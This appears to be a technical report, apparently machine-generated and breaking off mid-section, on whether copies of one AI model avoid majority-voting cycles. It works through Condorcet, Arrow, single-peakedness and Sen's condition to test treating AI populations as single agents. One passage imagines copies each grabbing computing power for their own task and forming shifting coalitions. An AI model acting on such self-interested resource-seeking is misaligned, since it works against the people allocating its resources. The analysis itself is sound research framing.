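# Whether Shared Training Removes Voting Cycles Among Copies of One AI Model

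## Majority cycles and why they matter for populations of AI agents

A majority vote settles a choice between two options, unless the votes tie. With three or more options, a group can vote on them two at a time, but the results may be inconsistent. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the problem that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when every member of the group has consistent preferences.

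The smallest example has three voters and three options. Each voter has a ranking, an ordering of the options from best to worst.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) compares the options in pairs. A beats B by two to one because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by two to one because voters 1 and 2 prefer B. Even though A beats B and B beats C, C beats A by two to one because voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

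Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Each voter's preferences are transitive because the voter ranks the options from best to worst. A group's majority preference between two options is for the one more members prefer. In this group, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences are not transitive. This pattern is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle.

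*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a paper on comparing AI agents, takes three raters with these rankings. It assigns +1 when a rater prefers the first option of a pair and −1 when the rater prefers the second, then averages the scores for each pair. The average for A against B is (1 − 1 + 1)/3, or one third, and it is the same for B against C and for C against A. Because the margins are equal, the votes give no reason to break the cycle at one place rather than another.

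### Arrow's theorem

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow took up the search in general form. He asked which rules could turn the rankings of individuals into a preference for the group while meeting some modest-looking conditions. In their modern form there are five:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings whatever.
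- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single member's preferences prevail in every case.
- The group's preference between two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five. A rule can escape only by giving something up. The Borda count, which awards points for each place on a voter's list, never yields a cycle, but under it the group's preference between two options can turn on where the voters put a third. (On Condorcet's three rankings all the options get the same score, which is not much help either.)

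The first condition on the list, unrestricted domain, is the most relevant to populations of AI agents. It is very demanding because the rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings. If ties are allowed, one voter can rank three options in 13 ways, so three voters can produce 2,197 combinations. Arrow required this much because someone who must choose a rule before learning anything about people's tastes has to be ready for all of them. Someone who knows something about those tastes in advance can exclude some combinations. Such a limit on which combinations can occur is called a domain restriction, and copies of a single AI model look like a case where an observer knows a good deal in advance.

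The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how restricting voters' preferences can prevent cycles without changing the voting rule. Zelig, who has no preferences of his own, sits on a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever is closest to him. Two of the three rankings are therefore always identical. Those two members outvote the third wherever he disagrees, so the majority preference is their shared ranking and never cycles.

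A restriction has to remove the right combinations, though. Arrow's result holds under much weaker conditions than a fully unrestricted domain, and a typical proof needs only three options that the members can rank in any way. Condorcet's combination can then still occur among those three, however well the members agree about everything else. His rankings also fall outside the best-known restriction. As Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, they are not single-peaked, meaning that the options cannot be arranged on one line so that each voter likes options less the further they lie from that voter's favourite.

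### Treating a population as one agent

Unified-agent reasoning means predicting what a population of AI systems will do by treating it as one agent with one consistent set of goals. An analyst can then work out from those goals what the population will seek and what it will resist. The forum post *AI will multiply* observes that work on AI alignment typically treats AIs as single entities, and accepts this as a good approximation, although its author expects AIs to split into many coordinated agents. Jan Kulveit, in *The Pando Problem*, notes that talk of an AI scheming or preserving its goals implies an individual that does so, an assumption that ultimately comes from experience with humans. Economists simplify in the same way when they replace many different people with one "representative agent", and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses Condorcet's voters to show how this can go wrong.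 Although each of the three voters is perfectly consistent, the representative agent formed by pooling their choices picks A over B two thirds of the time and B over C two thirds of the time, but A over C only one third. A single person who followed one ranking with occasional slips would not choose like that.

A group whose majority preferences cycle fits this picture badly, because whichever option it chooses, a majority prefers another. If it settles on A, two of the three members would rather have C; if it moves to C, two would rather have B; and if it moves to B, two would rather return to A. This problem doesn't depend on formal ballots, which AI agents seldom hold. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models agents who influence one another's choice of response. If their combined preferences, weighted by influence, favour one response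 over every other in pairwise comparison, the agents can all converge only on that response. If the comparisons cycle, they cannot all converge on any response. When a group does have a procedure that forces a decision, whoever sets the order of votes can steer the outcome. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an observer who knew all three rankings but not the order of votes could not predict the outcome.

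In 1954 the economist James Buchanan questioned why a group should be expected to have a ranking at all, and charged Arrow with transferring properties of individual choice to collective choice. His objection has some force as a complaint about democracy, but it does not defend unified-agent reasoning, which makes the same transfer. Arrow later gave a different reason for wanting transitivity: it makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. Charles Plott worked this out in 1973 for groups that split the options into smaller sets, choose from each, and then choose among the winners. Swarms of AI agents could easily work like this, with subagents each reporting a best candidate to an orchestrating agent. In Condorcet's example, a group that starts from the sets {A, B} and {B, C} chooses A, but the same group chooses B if it starts from {A, C} and {B, C}.

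Plott also found that path independence does not require a full ranking; transitive strict preferences are enough, even if indifference is not transitive. This helps only a little, because Allan Gibbard showed that every rule meeting this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some fixed set a veto over the group's strict preferences.

### What counts as a copy

Training a large model costs far more than running it, so a developer with one good model has good reason to run many copies of it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the seventeen are one agent or seventeen. This is hard to answer partly because "copying" an AI can mean several things. A developer, or the AI itself, may copy only the weights, the numbers that training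 adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The copy may also include the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, or the whole conversation up to that point.

Exact copies are running instances with the same weights, though their instructions and context may differ. A fine-tuned copy is a model that a developer makes by further training a shared base model, so its weights are close but not identical to those of other models trained from that base. The post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* makes a similar distinction, using "parameter identity" for identical weights and "pretrain identity" for descent from the same original training run. In one of its examples, developers fine-tune a monitor from the same base model as the system it watches, and it is intuitively unclear whether the two are the same AI.

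Exact copies of a model may rank the same plans differently if they have different instructions. For example, a firm might tell one copy to keep costs down, another to finish quickly and a third to avoid complaints. Training can also create such differences. *Different senses* describes a game in which one model plays a red, a blue and a green player, and each player's actions are reinforced according to that player's own reward, so the players share weights but have different objectives. The post also describes the reverse case, in which Claude and GPT take turns in a conversation but the training treats them as a single player. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports experiments with six ways of framing an AI's self, including as its weights, a single instance and a character, so even what counts as one agent is open to dispute.

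Having the same weights is therefore different from having the same rankings. Here, homogeneity means the degree to which members of a population hold the same rankings. A model's ranking is defined by what it picks when it has to choose. Arbel and colleagues treat goals in a similar way. In their account of agency, they consider only whether a collection of AIs behaves as if it were rationally pursuing goals, and they leave consciousness aside.

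### The argument in four steps

The case for treating a population of copies as one agent, in spite of Condorcet, can be put like this:

1. Shared training makes the copies' rankings alike.
2. Alike rankings exclude majority cycles.
3. A group without majority cycles has consistent goals.
4. A group with consistent goals can be treated as one agent.

Arguments about catastrophic risk that treat the copies as a single agent need to show that the copies rank options alike, that their majority votes therefore never cycle, and that they therefore form an agent. Someone could accept the first two claims and still doubt the third.

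Researchers can test whether shared training makes rankings alike by putting the same choices to many instances of one model, to its fine-tuned copies and to unrelated models, and comparing the answers. They also have to check that each instance has a transitive ranking, which Condorcet's example assumes. Behaviour is an imperfect guide because, as Arbel and colleagues warn, two instances may act similarly while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

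The link between alike rankings and the absence of cycles is mathematical. Theorems can identify sets of rankings that never produce a cycle, and probability models can estimate how often cycles arise when rankings are correlated but not identical. Much depends on how alike the rankings are. Zelig's committee cannot produce a cycle because two of its three members agree completely. In Condorcet's example, any two voters agree on only one of the three pairs. Most populations of copies presumably lie between these cases.

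A majority preference that is transitive over one set of options on one occasion is not enough to give a population consistent goals. Experiments with interacting copies are the natural evidence, since they can show whether a population keeps the same preference after its members see what the others are doing. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments on populations of agents running on a single language model, in which each agent could support one of two opinions. On one of the questions tested, populations that started evenly divided consistently gathered on the same side, but when enough agents started with the opposite opinion, the population gathered there instead. This instability is different from Condorcet's, because two options can never form a majority cycle.

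The last step, from consistent goals to one agent, is partly philosophical. Christian List (2021) starts from the view that organised collectives such as corporations, courts and states can function as goal-directed agents, which supports the idea of a group agent but only for organised groups. Arbel and colleagues offer a more practical test using identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom the authorities cannot tell apart. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, the law has to treat them as two agents, because punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. The law has to treat them as one agent if each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, because they will then gladly take the blame for each other.

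For AI systems, the corresponding evidence is how copies respond to one another's gains, losses and requests. Some of that behaviour may come from training for teamwork rather than from shared goals. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training models to serve as subagents might make them more likely to cooperate with other agents in general, comply with their requests and copy what they do. Copies with these tendencies could act together even if they rank the options differently.

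## Theorems on which sets of rankings exclude cycles

A group of copies cannot have a majority cycle if more than half of its members hold the same ranking, however many options there are and whatever the other members think. The members of this bloc vote the same way on every pair of options and outnumber everyone else, so the majority preference is their ranking. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, calls such a bloc a permanent majority. He also shows that even one member who is on the winning side of every vote is enough to exclude cycles, because the majority preference then matches that member's ranking, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

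A bloc of less than half does not rule out a cycle. Suppose 40% of the copies rank the options A-B-C from best to worst, 30% rank them B-C-A and 30% rank them C-A-B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The cycle remains if the A-B-C bloc grows to 49% and the B-C-A and C-A-B blocs shrink to 26% and 25%, with majorities of 74%, 75% and 51%. C beats A until the A-B-C bloc reaches half of the group.

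### Rankings that fit one line

Members can also avoid cycles while agreeing about much less. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that when rankings are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that this result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension.

The proof assumes an odd number of members, ordered by where their favourites fall on the line. M is the middle member's favourite. In a vote between M and any option to its right, everyone whose favourite is M or lies to its left prefers M, because the other option is further from their favourite in the same direction. These members are a majority, so M wins. The same argument in mirror image shows that M beats every option to its left. When M is removed, the remaining options still form a line on which every ranking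 is single-peaked, so a new median favourite beats all the others. Repeating this step orders the options so that each one beats every option below it, which rules out a cycle.

None of this requires the members to like the same things. Suppose three copies of a model have to settle on a low, middle or high level of caution for some task:

| Copy | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
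| 1 | low | middle | high |
| 2 | high | middle | low |
| 3 | middle | high | low |

Copies 1 and 2 hold opposite rankings, but majority voting still ranks the options middle-high-low. Middle beats both high and low by two to one, and high beats low by two to one.

In Condorcet's example, any two voters agree on one of the three pairs of options, which makes three agreements out of a possible nine. Among these copies, 1 and 2 agree on no pairs, 1 and 3 agree on one, and 2 and 3 agree on two, which also makes three out of nine. A researcher who measured only the average agreement between members would give both groups the same score, although only Condorcet's voters produce a cycle.

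Still, requiring every ranking to fit one line is a strong condition. A single-peaked ranking must put one end of the line last, one end of what remains second to last, and so on, so only 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings of m options qualify. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, calculate that this is two thirds of all rankings with three options, 13% with five, and only about 1% with seven.

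The majority preference of such a group may also match no member's ranking. Miller proves that with three options and an odd number of members, a group without a cycle always has at least one member whose ranking is the majority preference. With four options this can fail. In one of his examples, restated here with caution levels numbered 1 to 4, three copies have the rankings 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1 and 3-2-1-4. All three fit the line, but the majority preference is 2-3-1-4, which none of them holds. Miller thinks this hardly matters, because the median voter still gets its favourite and is outvoted only on the order of two options that would not have won anyway. It can matter for predicting what a group will do. If levels 2 and 3 became unavailable, the group would choose level 1, while an analyst who had studied only the median copy would expect level 4.

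### Sen's value restriction

*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) gives a condition that covers Black's and several others. A group's rankings are value-restricted if, among any three options, there is one that no member ranks best, one that no member ranks in the middle, or one that no member ranks worst. The majority preference is transitive if the rankings are value-restricted, the number of members is odd, and nobody is indifferent between options.

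Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, prove this with elementary inequalities. The idea behind them is that any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If one majority prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, someone in both ranks the options A-B-C. If a majority also prefers C to A, then by the same reasoning someone ranks them B-C-A and someone else ranks them C-A-B. A cycle in this direction therefore needs all three of Condorcet's rankings. A cycle in the opposite direction needs A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. Within each of these two sets, every option comes first once, second once and third once. Barring one option from one position therefore removes a ranking from each set, so neither cycle can form.

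Checking three options at a time is enough to rule out cycles, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Say that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The condition can hold in different ways. On a line, the option between the other two is never ranked last. A half measure may never be ranked first. For example, when copies are repairing a program, a quick patch might be no copy's first choice because each prefers either a full rewrite or leaving the code alone. An option that polarises the group is never ranked in the middle. Every copy might rank asking a human for permission either first or last, for example. The pattern may differ from one set of three options to the next, so the group doesn't need to order all the options along a single line.

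Elsholtz and List suspect that nobody can usefully generalise Sen's condition, value restriction, any further with a condition that depends only on which rankings occur and not on how many members hold each. Such conditions are more useful for AI systems than for electorates, because a developer can start more copies at any time. A bloc of 60 in a population of 100 has a guaranteed majority, but loses that guarantee if someone starts another 30 copies with other rankings. Value restriction still holds after any such change in numbers, apart from ties, provided the new copies add no new rankings.

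### What shared training could supply

So a group can avoid cycles through agreement, when enough members hold the same ranking, or through structure, when their rankings differ but fit a common pattern. List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, makes much the same distinction between agreement at a substantive level and agreement at a "meta-level". For single-peaked rankings, meta-level agreement means that people share a dimension for judging the options even if they disagree about which is best. Niemi (1969), in *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, likewise interprets Black's theorem to mean that complete agreement on the dimension is enough to avoid cycles.

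Shared training could plausibly produce either a common ranking or a common line. Exact copies with the same instructions and similar contexts will probably rank most options alike. Copies with different instructions are less likely to share a ranking, but they may still share a line. If a developer tells one copy to be bold, another to be balanced and a third to be careful, their favourites will probably differ. All three may still place the middle level of caution between the other two, because they learned what "low" and "high" mean from the same data. Training would then set the order of the options along the line, and instructions would determine where each copy's favourite falls. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by having the copies rank options three at a time and checking whether each set contains an option that no copy ranks last.

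It will not hold for every kind of instruction. The firm described earlier tells one copy to look after cost, another speed and the third complaints. Suppose plan A is the cheapest, followed by B and then C. B is the quickest, followed by C and then A, and C causes the fewest complaints, followed by A and then B. If each copy follows its instruction, their rankings are those in Condorcet's example. This can happen even if the copies share all their concepts and agree on every fact about the plans.

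Ottonelli and Porello argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that sharing a dimension is a highly demanding condition and very inhospitable to pluralism. They are writing about democracies, where people are supposed to see issues in different ways. The objection about pluralism is weaker for copies of one model, which start out seeing most things the same way. But the condition is still demanding for copies, because each one must both recognise the dimension and rank by it.

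Evidence from human voters suggests that rankings can fit a line other than the obvious one. *Voting cycles and the structure of individual preferences* analyses "thermometer" ratings of presidential candidates from national samples in the United States. It was rare for all the rankings to fit one line, but a fairly high proportion usually did. The best-fitting line often reflected strong feelings for or against particular candidates and had nothing to do with party or with left and right. Anyone looking for a line that fits the rankings of AI copies would likewise have to try many orderings of the options, not just the one that seems natural to a human.

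When most copies share a ranking, an observer can learn what the group prefers by testing a few of them. If the copies agree only on how the options are ordered along a line, the observer has to find the median, which can move. In the example with three levels of caution, suppose the third copy switches to low-middle-high. The group's ranking then changes from middle-high-low to low-middle-high. The group is consistent both before and after the switch, but an observer who had treated it as one agent would have to conclude that the agent had changed its mind.

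### Groups that only partly fit a line

Real groups will seldom fit a line completely, and Feld and Grofman show that a single ranking that doesn't fit can be enough to create a cycle. Suppose that, of 101 copies, 50 rank the options A-B-C, 50 rank them B-C-A and one ranks them C-A-B. All but the last fit the line that runs from A through B to C. But A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. The one exception can create this cycle only because the other two groups are exactly equal in size. If a single copy switched from B-C-A to A-B-C, 51 of the 101 copies would rank the options A-B-C, and that majority would rule out a cycle.

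Niemi studied how often such accidents happen. He drew random rankings of three options, found the line that fitted the most voters, and compared that number of voters with how often the group cycled. With three voters, all three fitted one line in about 78% of cases, and none of those groups cycled. In the other 22%, only two fitted, and a quarter of those groups cycled. Gehrlein and Fishburn, in *Condorcet's Paradox and Anonymous Preference Profiles*, list the number of voters on the best line among measures of "social homogeneity". However, it measures shared structure rather than how similar the rankings are, since two voters with opposite rankings fit a line perfectly.

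Niemi also found that, for any fixed proportion of voters on the line, larger groups were less likely to cycle. Feld and Grofman traced this to votes that cancel. Someone who ranks three options A-B-C and someone who ranks them C-B-A vote against each other on every pair, so removing both changes no result. After removing as many such opposites as possible, at most three different rankings are left. The majority preference over those options is transitive if the remaining rankings are single-peaked, or if one of them accounts for more than half of the remaining members. With more options, the same must hold for every three of them. (Elsholtz and List state an equivalent condition, in which exactly half is also enough.)

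A fairly small bloc can therefore decide the group's whole ranking. Suppose 30% of the copies rank the options A-B-C, 20% B-C-A, 20% C-A-B, 15% A-C-B and 15% B-A-C. B-C-A is the opposite of A-C-B, and C-A-B is the opposite of B-A-C, so cancelling opposite rankings leaves 30% for A-B-C and 5% each for B-C-A and C-A-B. The group's ranking is A-B-C, with majorities of 65% for A over B, 65% for B over C and 60% for A over C. The 30% bloc succeeds, although a 40% bloc failed in the earlier example, because most of the other copies' rankings now cancel out.

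Feld and Grofman extended Niemi's result to any number of options. If voters off the line rank the options at random, their votes tend to cancel out, so in a large group the chance of a cycle falls towards zero once the proportion on the line exceeds what chance would produce. That threshold is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five. A small coherent minority can even impose its order on a large majority with random rankings. For example, when 10,000 voters choose at random between two options, the typical lead is about 100 votes, so a bloc of 300 with one ranking would almost always decide the result. Among 100 random voters the typical lead is ten, and a bloc of three would often fail.

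With three options, there are only three possible lines, one for each option in the middle, and every ranking fits two of them. The best line therefore fits at least two thirds of any group, and in Condorcet's example it fits exactly two of the three voters. A study that found 67% of copies on a line would have found only the minimum that holds for any group. A higher figure doesn't by itself rule out a cycle. In the 40/30/30 example, the best line fits 70% of the members, but the group cycles however large it is, because none of the rankings has an opposite to cancel it.

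For copies of a model, it therefore matters whether the exceptions are random, and there is reason to doubt that they would be. Two copies with the same weights that misread a question may well misread it in the same way. If all the copies do so, they become more alike, which helps prevent cycles. But cycles can arise if instructions or fine-tuning divide the copies into several blocs, each departing from the line in its own way. Feld and Grofman acknowledge that when several small groups each see the options along a different line, their combined preference is not guaranteed to be transitive.

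On the other hand, voters' tendency to order the options along the same line need not be strong. Feld and Grofman suggest that news media that always describe politics in terms of left and right could make a large electorate's majority preferences follow that order, even if individual citizens are only slightly more likely than chance to see politics that way. Training on common data might do the same for copies of a model, and the effect would probably be more than slight.

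### Voters who depart from a shared model

Richards (2005), in *Collective Choice with Uncertain Domain Models*, a technical report from MIT, replaced the line with a looser structure, a network in which links join similar options. Each voter likes one option best, then the options linked to it, and is indifferent among the rest. In most of his simulations any two options had an even chance of being linked, and he drew the number of voters behind each favourite at random. He ran between 200 and 500 trials of each set-up and counted how often no option beat all the others. This count misses cycles among options that all lose to an overall winner.

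When every voter followed the shared network, fewer than 5% of trials had no winner. Richards then tested two departures from it. In the first, each voter kept its favourite but replaced the shared network with its own fixed set of random links. As the number of options grew, the share of trials without a winner rose to about 20% and then fell. In the second, voters kept their favourites but chose at random each time they compared two other options. With ten options, about 90% of these trials had no winner.

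The gap between 20% and 90% bears directly on AI systems. Voters with odd but stable preferences did limited harm, while those whose preferences changed from one comparison to the next made a stable outcome almost impossible. Strictly speaking, the second group had no rankings. Whether copies of a model agree with one another may therefore matter less than whether each copy answers consistently when it compares the same options in different pairs.

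Smaller departures also left some trials without a winner. This happened in about 12% of trials when one type of voter out of four voted haphazardly on everything but its favourite. With one type out of eight, the haphazard voters were a smaller part of the group, but the figure rose to about 22% because there were more options for them to confuse. Richards found that spreading the same amount of haphazard voting evenly over the whole population had roughly the same effect. A developer would therefore gain little by making every copy slightly erratic instead of having a few erratic ones.

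Richards also tried a milder disturbance, in which voters chose haphazardly only when neither option was their favourite or linked to it. This made little difference in densely linked networks, but in sparse ones, such as a simple chain, very small amounts often left the group without a winner. A chain is his model's closest equivalent to Black's line, and each option on it has at most two neighbours, so most comparisons can be disturbed. This weakens the case for relying on a common line, because copies might reliably place their favourites on it and still give unsteady answers about options they all consider poor.

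Richards also kept the network fixed and redrew the numbers of voters, and the new winner matched the old one only about 40% of the time. Shared structure made it likely that some option would win, but which one depended on the make-up of the group, much as the winner on a line depends on where the median voter is.

### Arrow's theorem on restricted sets of rankings

Arrow's impossibility theorem depends on requiring a voting rule to work for every combination of rankings. If all rankings must be single-peaked along one given ordering of the options, and the number of members is odd, majority voting meets all his other conditions.

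*May's theorem in one dimension* contains a stronger result for strict single-peaked rankings. Among rules that settle each pair by a vote on that pair, majority rule is the only one that treats all members alike, treats all options alike, respects unanimity and never gives an intransitive result. Even majority rule meets all four conditions only when the number of members is odd. For example, if two copies have the rankings A-B-C and B-C-A, both prefer B to C, but they split on A against B and on A against C. The group would then be indifferent between A and B and between A and C, but strictly prefer B to C, which is intransitive. Exact ties will be uncommon in a large population, so this is a minor problem.

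Suppose the copies always agree on a ranking, whatever it is. Any rule that respects unanimity must then adopt that ranking, so the result is always transitive. Arrow's conditions still cannot all hold, because he defines a dictator as someone whose preferences prevail in every case. Every copy fits that definition simply by agreeing with the others, which violates his condition that there be no dictator.

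The failure of the condition is harmless because nobody needs protection from a dictator of this kind. It even helps an observer, who can learn the group's ranking from any one copy. A common line gives a much weaker result. It lets majority voting avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, but the members still have to vote before anyone knows what the group prefers.

### Linked yes-or-no questions

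Majority votes can also go wrong when groups of agents form joint judgments without ranking anything. Suppose three copies are reviewing a software patch, and all accept that they should install it only if it works and is safe.

| Copy | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each copy is consistent, but majorities hold that the patch works, that it is safe, and that the copies should not install it, a pattern called the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem for judgments of this kind, a counterpart to Arrow's theorem for rankings. The group's decision depends on whether it votes on the reasons or on the conclusion, so an analyst who knew all nine answers would also need to know the procedure to predict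 the decision.

List applies his two kinds of agreement to judgments as well as to preferences. Majority judgments are consistent if an odd number of copies can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all at one end and those who answer no are all at the other. This is because the middle copy is then always in the majority, and its own answers are consistent. The three reviewers cannot be ordered this way. The first two questions require copy 1 to be in the middle, but it is the only one to answer yes to the third, which would put it at an end.

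The majority's answers can contradict each other even when the copies agree at a high rate on each question. Suppose ten copies run ten safety checks on a patch, which must pass all of them to be installed, and each copy concludes that the patch fails just one check, a different one for each copy. Any two copies agree on eight of the ten checks, and all ten vote against installing the patch. Yet the patch passes every check by nine votes to one. If six of the copies instead conclude that the patch fails the same single check, the contradiction disappears. The patch fails that check by at least six votes to four, and the majority's answers match those of the six on every check and on installation.

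## Cases where nearly identical agents still cycle

The ten copies that checked a patch agreed on most questions but still contradicted themselves as a group. Group preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way. Copies with the same weights and instructions may each want something for themselves, or they may rank every outcome alike but disagree about which risks to take. Their favourite outcomes may differ only slightly, but along two dimensions. And if one model's own preferences form a cycle, its copies will vote unanimously for each step of that cycle. Unless a sentence names a source, the numbers in the examples below are illustrative and the calculations are this report's own.

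### Goals that refer to whoever holds them

Three exact copies have to divide 100 units of computing power by majority vote. Each has the same instruction, to get as much as it can for its own task. This is a self-referring goal, because its content depends on who holds it: copy 1 wants computing power for task 1, and copy 2 wants it for task 2. Three of the possible divisions are these:

| Division | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
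|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| z | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Copies 2 and 3 both get more from y than from x, so y beats x. Copies 1 and 3 get more from z than from y, so z beats y. But copies 1 and 2 get more from x than from z, so x beats z. The copies' rankings are x-z-y, y-x-z and z-y-x, which is Condorcet's example with different letters.

No proposal would end the cycle, because every division gives something to at least one copy, and the other two can take that share and split it. Even an equal split loses to x. Economists have studied this problem since at least 1961, when Ward's *Majority rule and allocation* showed that majority voting by selfish people on the distribution of income is intransitive.

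*Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, proposes a solution to a game of this kind, in which the groups backing three road-repair projects divide a fixed grant. The solution is a set of three divisions. In each, two groups get half the grant each and the third gets nothing. Any other division leaves at least two groups with less than half, and both would gain by splitting the grant evenly between themselves. But the three divisions in the solution aren't stable either. If groups 1 and 2 have half each, group 3 can offer group 1 60% and keep 40%. An analyst could perhaps predict that two of the three groups will team up, but not which two.

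The copies' interests are as opposed as they could be, because "my task" refers to a different task for each copy and one copy's gain is always a loss to the others. A researcher who questioned the copies one at a time might still find no difference between them, since each would say what it wanted in exactly the same words.

Copies that care about one another can still cycle. Suppose three copies are dividing a fixed amount of computing power among their tasks, and each values a unit for another copy's task at 90% of a unit for its own. A copy still loses a tenth of a unit's value when the unit goes to another task, so it votes exactly as it would if it cared only about its own. The cycle disappears only when each copy values the other tasks as much as its own. If extra computing power is worth less to a task that already has plenty, copies that care about each other will lean towards even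 splits. But as long as each still favours its own task a little, two of them can gain by taking a small amount from the third's share.

Copies of one model might agree to share equally and keep to the agreement, but nothing in their rankings would require them to. Anyone who expects an equal split is relying on the copies to keep their promises even when a majority could gain by breaking them.

To rule out this cycle, the copies' goals have to describe the same result no matter which copy holds them. "Finish as much of the combined work as possible" and "finish task 2 first" both do this. Voting before the copies know their tasks can also help. If each copy is equally likely to get any task, they all face the same prospects and have no reason to rank the divisions differently until they learn their assignments.

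### The same ranking with different strengths of preference

Suppose instead that the three copies have no separate interests. They all rank four outcomes A-B-C-D from best to worst, but they differ in how strongly they prefer one outcome to the next. Utilities are numbers that express the strength of these preferences. To value a gamble, a copy multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. It chooses the gamble with the highest total.

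The copies have to choose among three options. P gives B for certain, Q gives an even chance of A or C, and R gives a 70% chance of A and otherwise gives D. The last three columns show the value of each option.

| Copy | A | B | C | D | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 55 | 70 |

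Copy 1 ranks the gambles P-Q-R, copy 2 ranks them Q-R-P, and copy 3 ranks them R-P-Q. A majority therefore prefers P to Q (copies 1 and 3), Q to R (copies 1 and 2), and R to P (copies 2 and 3). All three copies rank the outcomes A, B, C and D identically, so a test of those rankings alone would find no difference between them.

Much smaller differences are enough. Let the utilities of A and D stay at 100 and 0, and let the copies value B and C at 61 and 30, 60 and 31, and 60 and 30. They now choose between these gambles:

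| Gamble | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 15% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| T | 5.9% | 40% | 50% | 4.1% |
| U | 33.1% | 10% | 20% | 36.9% |

Copy 1 values gambles S, T and U at 45.4, 45.3 and 45.2. Copy 2 values them at 45.2, 45.4 and 45.3, and copy 3 at 45.0, 44.9 and 45.1. Majorities therefore prefer S to T, T to U, and U to S. The cycle is fragile because it depends on probabilities set to a tenth of a percentage point. Little is at stake, since the choice of gamble changes each copy's value by at most 0.2 on a scale of 100.

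*Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (Zeckhauser, 1969) shows that no gamble can defeat a certain outcome that a majority ranks first. All three copies rank A first, so they would choose it unanimously if they could have it for certain. The cycle can matter only when they can't, which is common because ambitious plans usually carry some risk of failure.

Zeckhauser's own example concerns people who disagree about outcomes. A club of 101 members has to choose one entertainment for everyone. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet, and one loves musical comedy, which the others like only slightly more than their worst option. The musical is the median option and beats both others. But a coin toss between football and ballet beats the musical by 100 votes to 1. If the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet, football beats the coin toss by 51 to 50. Since the musical beats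 football, the majority preferences form a cycle. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives further examples in which majority preferences are transitive until the group can also choose mixtures of its options.

This weakens the protection against cycles that copies get when their rankings fit one line. In the earlier example with low, middle and high caution, the middle level won, but copies 1 and 2, whose favourites were low and high, might both prefer a coin toss between those extremes. Zeckhauser works out when this can happen with three voters. Suppose each voter gives its best option a utility of 100 and its worst 0. No gamble on the extremes beats the middle option if the two voters who favour the extremes give the middle option utilities that add up to more than 100. For instance, if they value it at 70 and 40, the first needs at least a 70% chance of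 its favourite to accept a gamble and the second needs at least 40%. No gamble can offer both, because those chances add up to 110%.

Copies with the same utilities never disagree about gambles, so they cannot cycle in this way. The scale doesn't matter, so a copy with utilities of 10, 8, 5 and 0 would choose exactly like copy 1. A weaker similarity is also enough. If the copies differ only in how much they value B, then as that value rises, the difference in expected utility between any two gambles changes at a constant rate, so the preference between them can switch at most once. Rankings with this property are called single-crossing. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, notes that an odd number of voters with single-crossing rankings always has a transitive majority preference, and that at least one voter's ranking matches it.

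This guarantee does not cover the copies in either table because they differ over B and over C separately. With four outcomes and three copies, each copy's utilities for B and C can be plotted as a point on a graph. If the three points fall on a straight line, no gambles will produce a cycle, leaving ties aside, but if they form a triangle, however small, some gambles will.

### Slightly different ideals in more than one dimension

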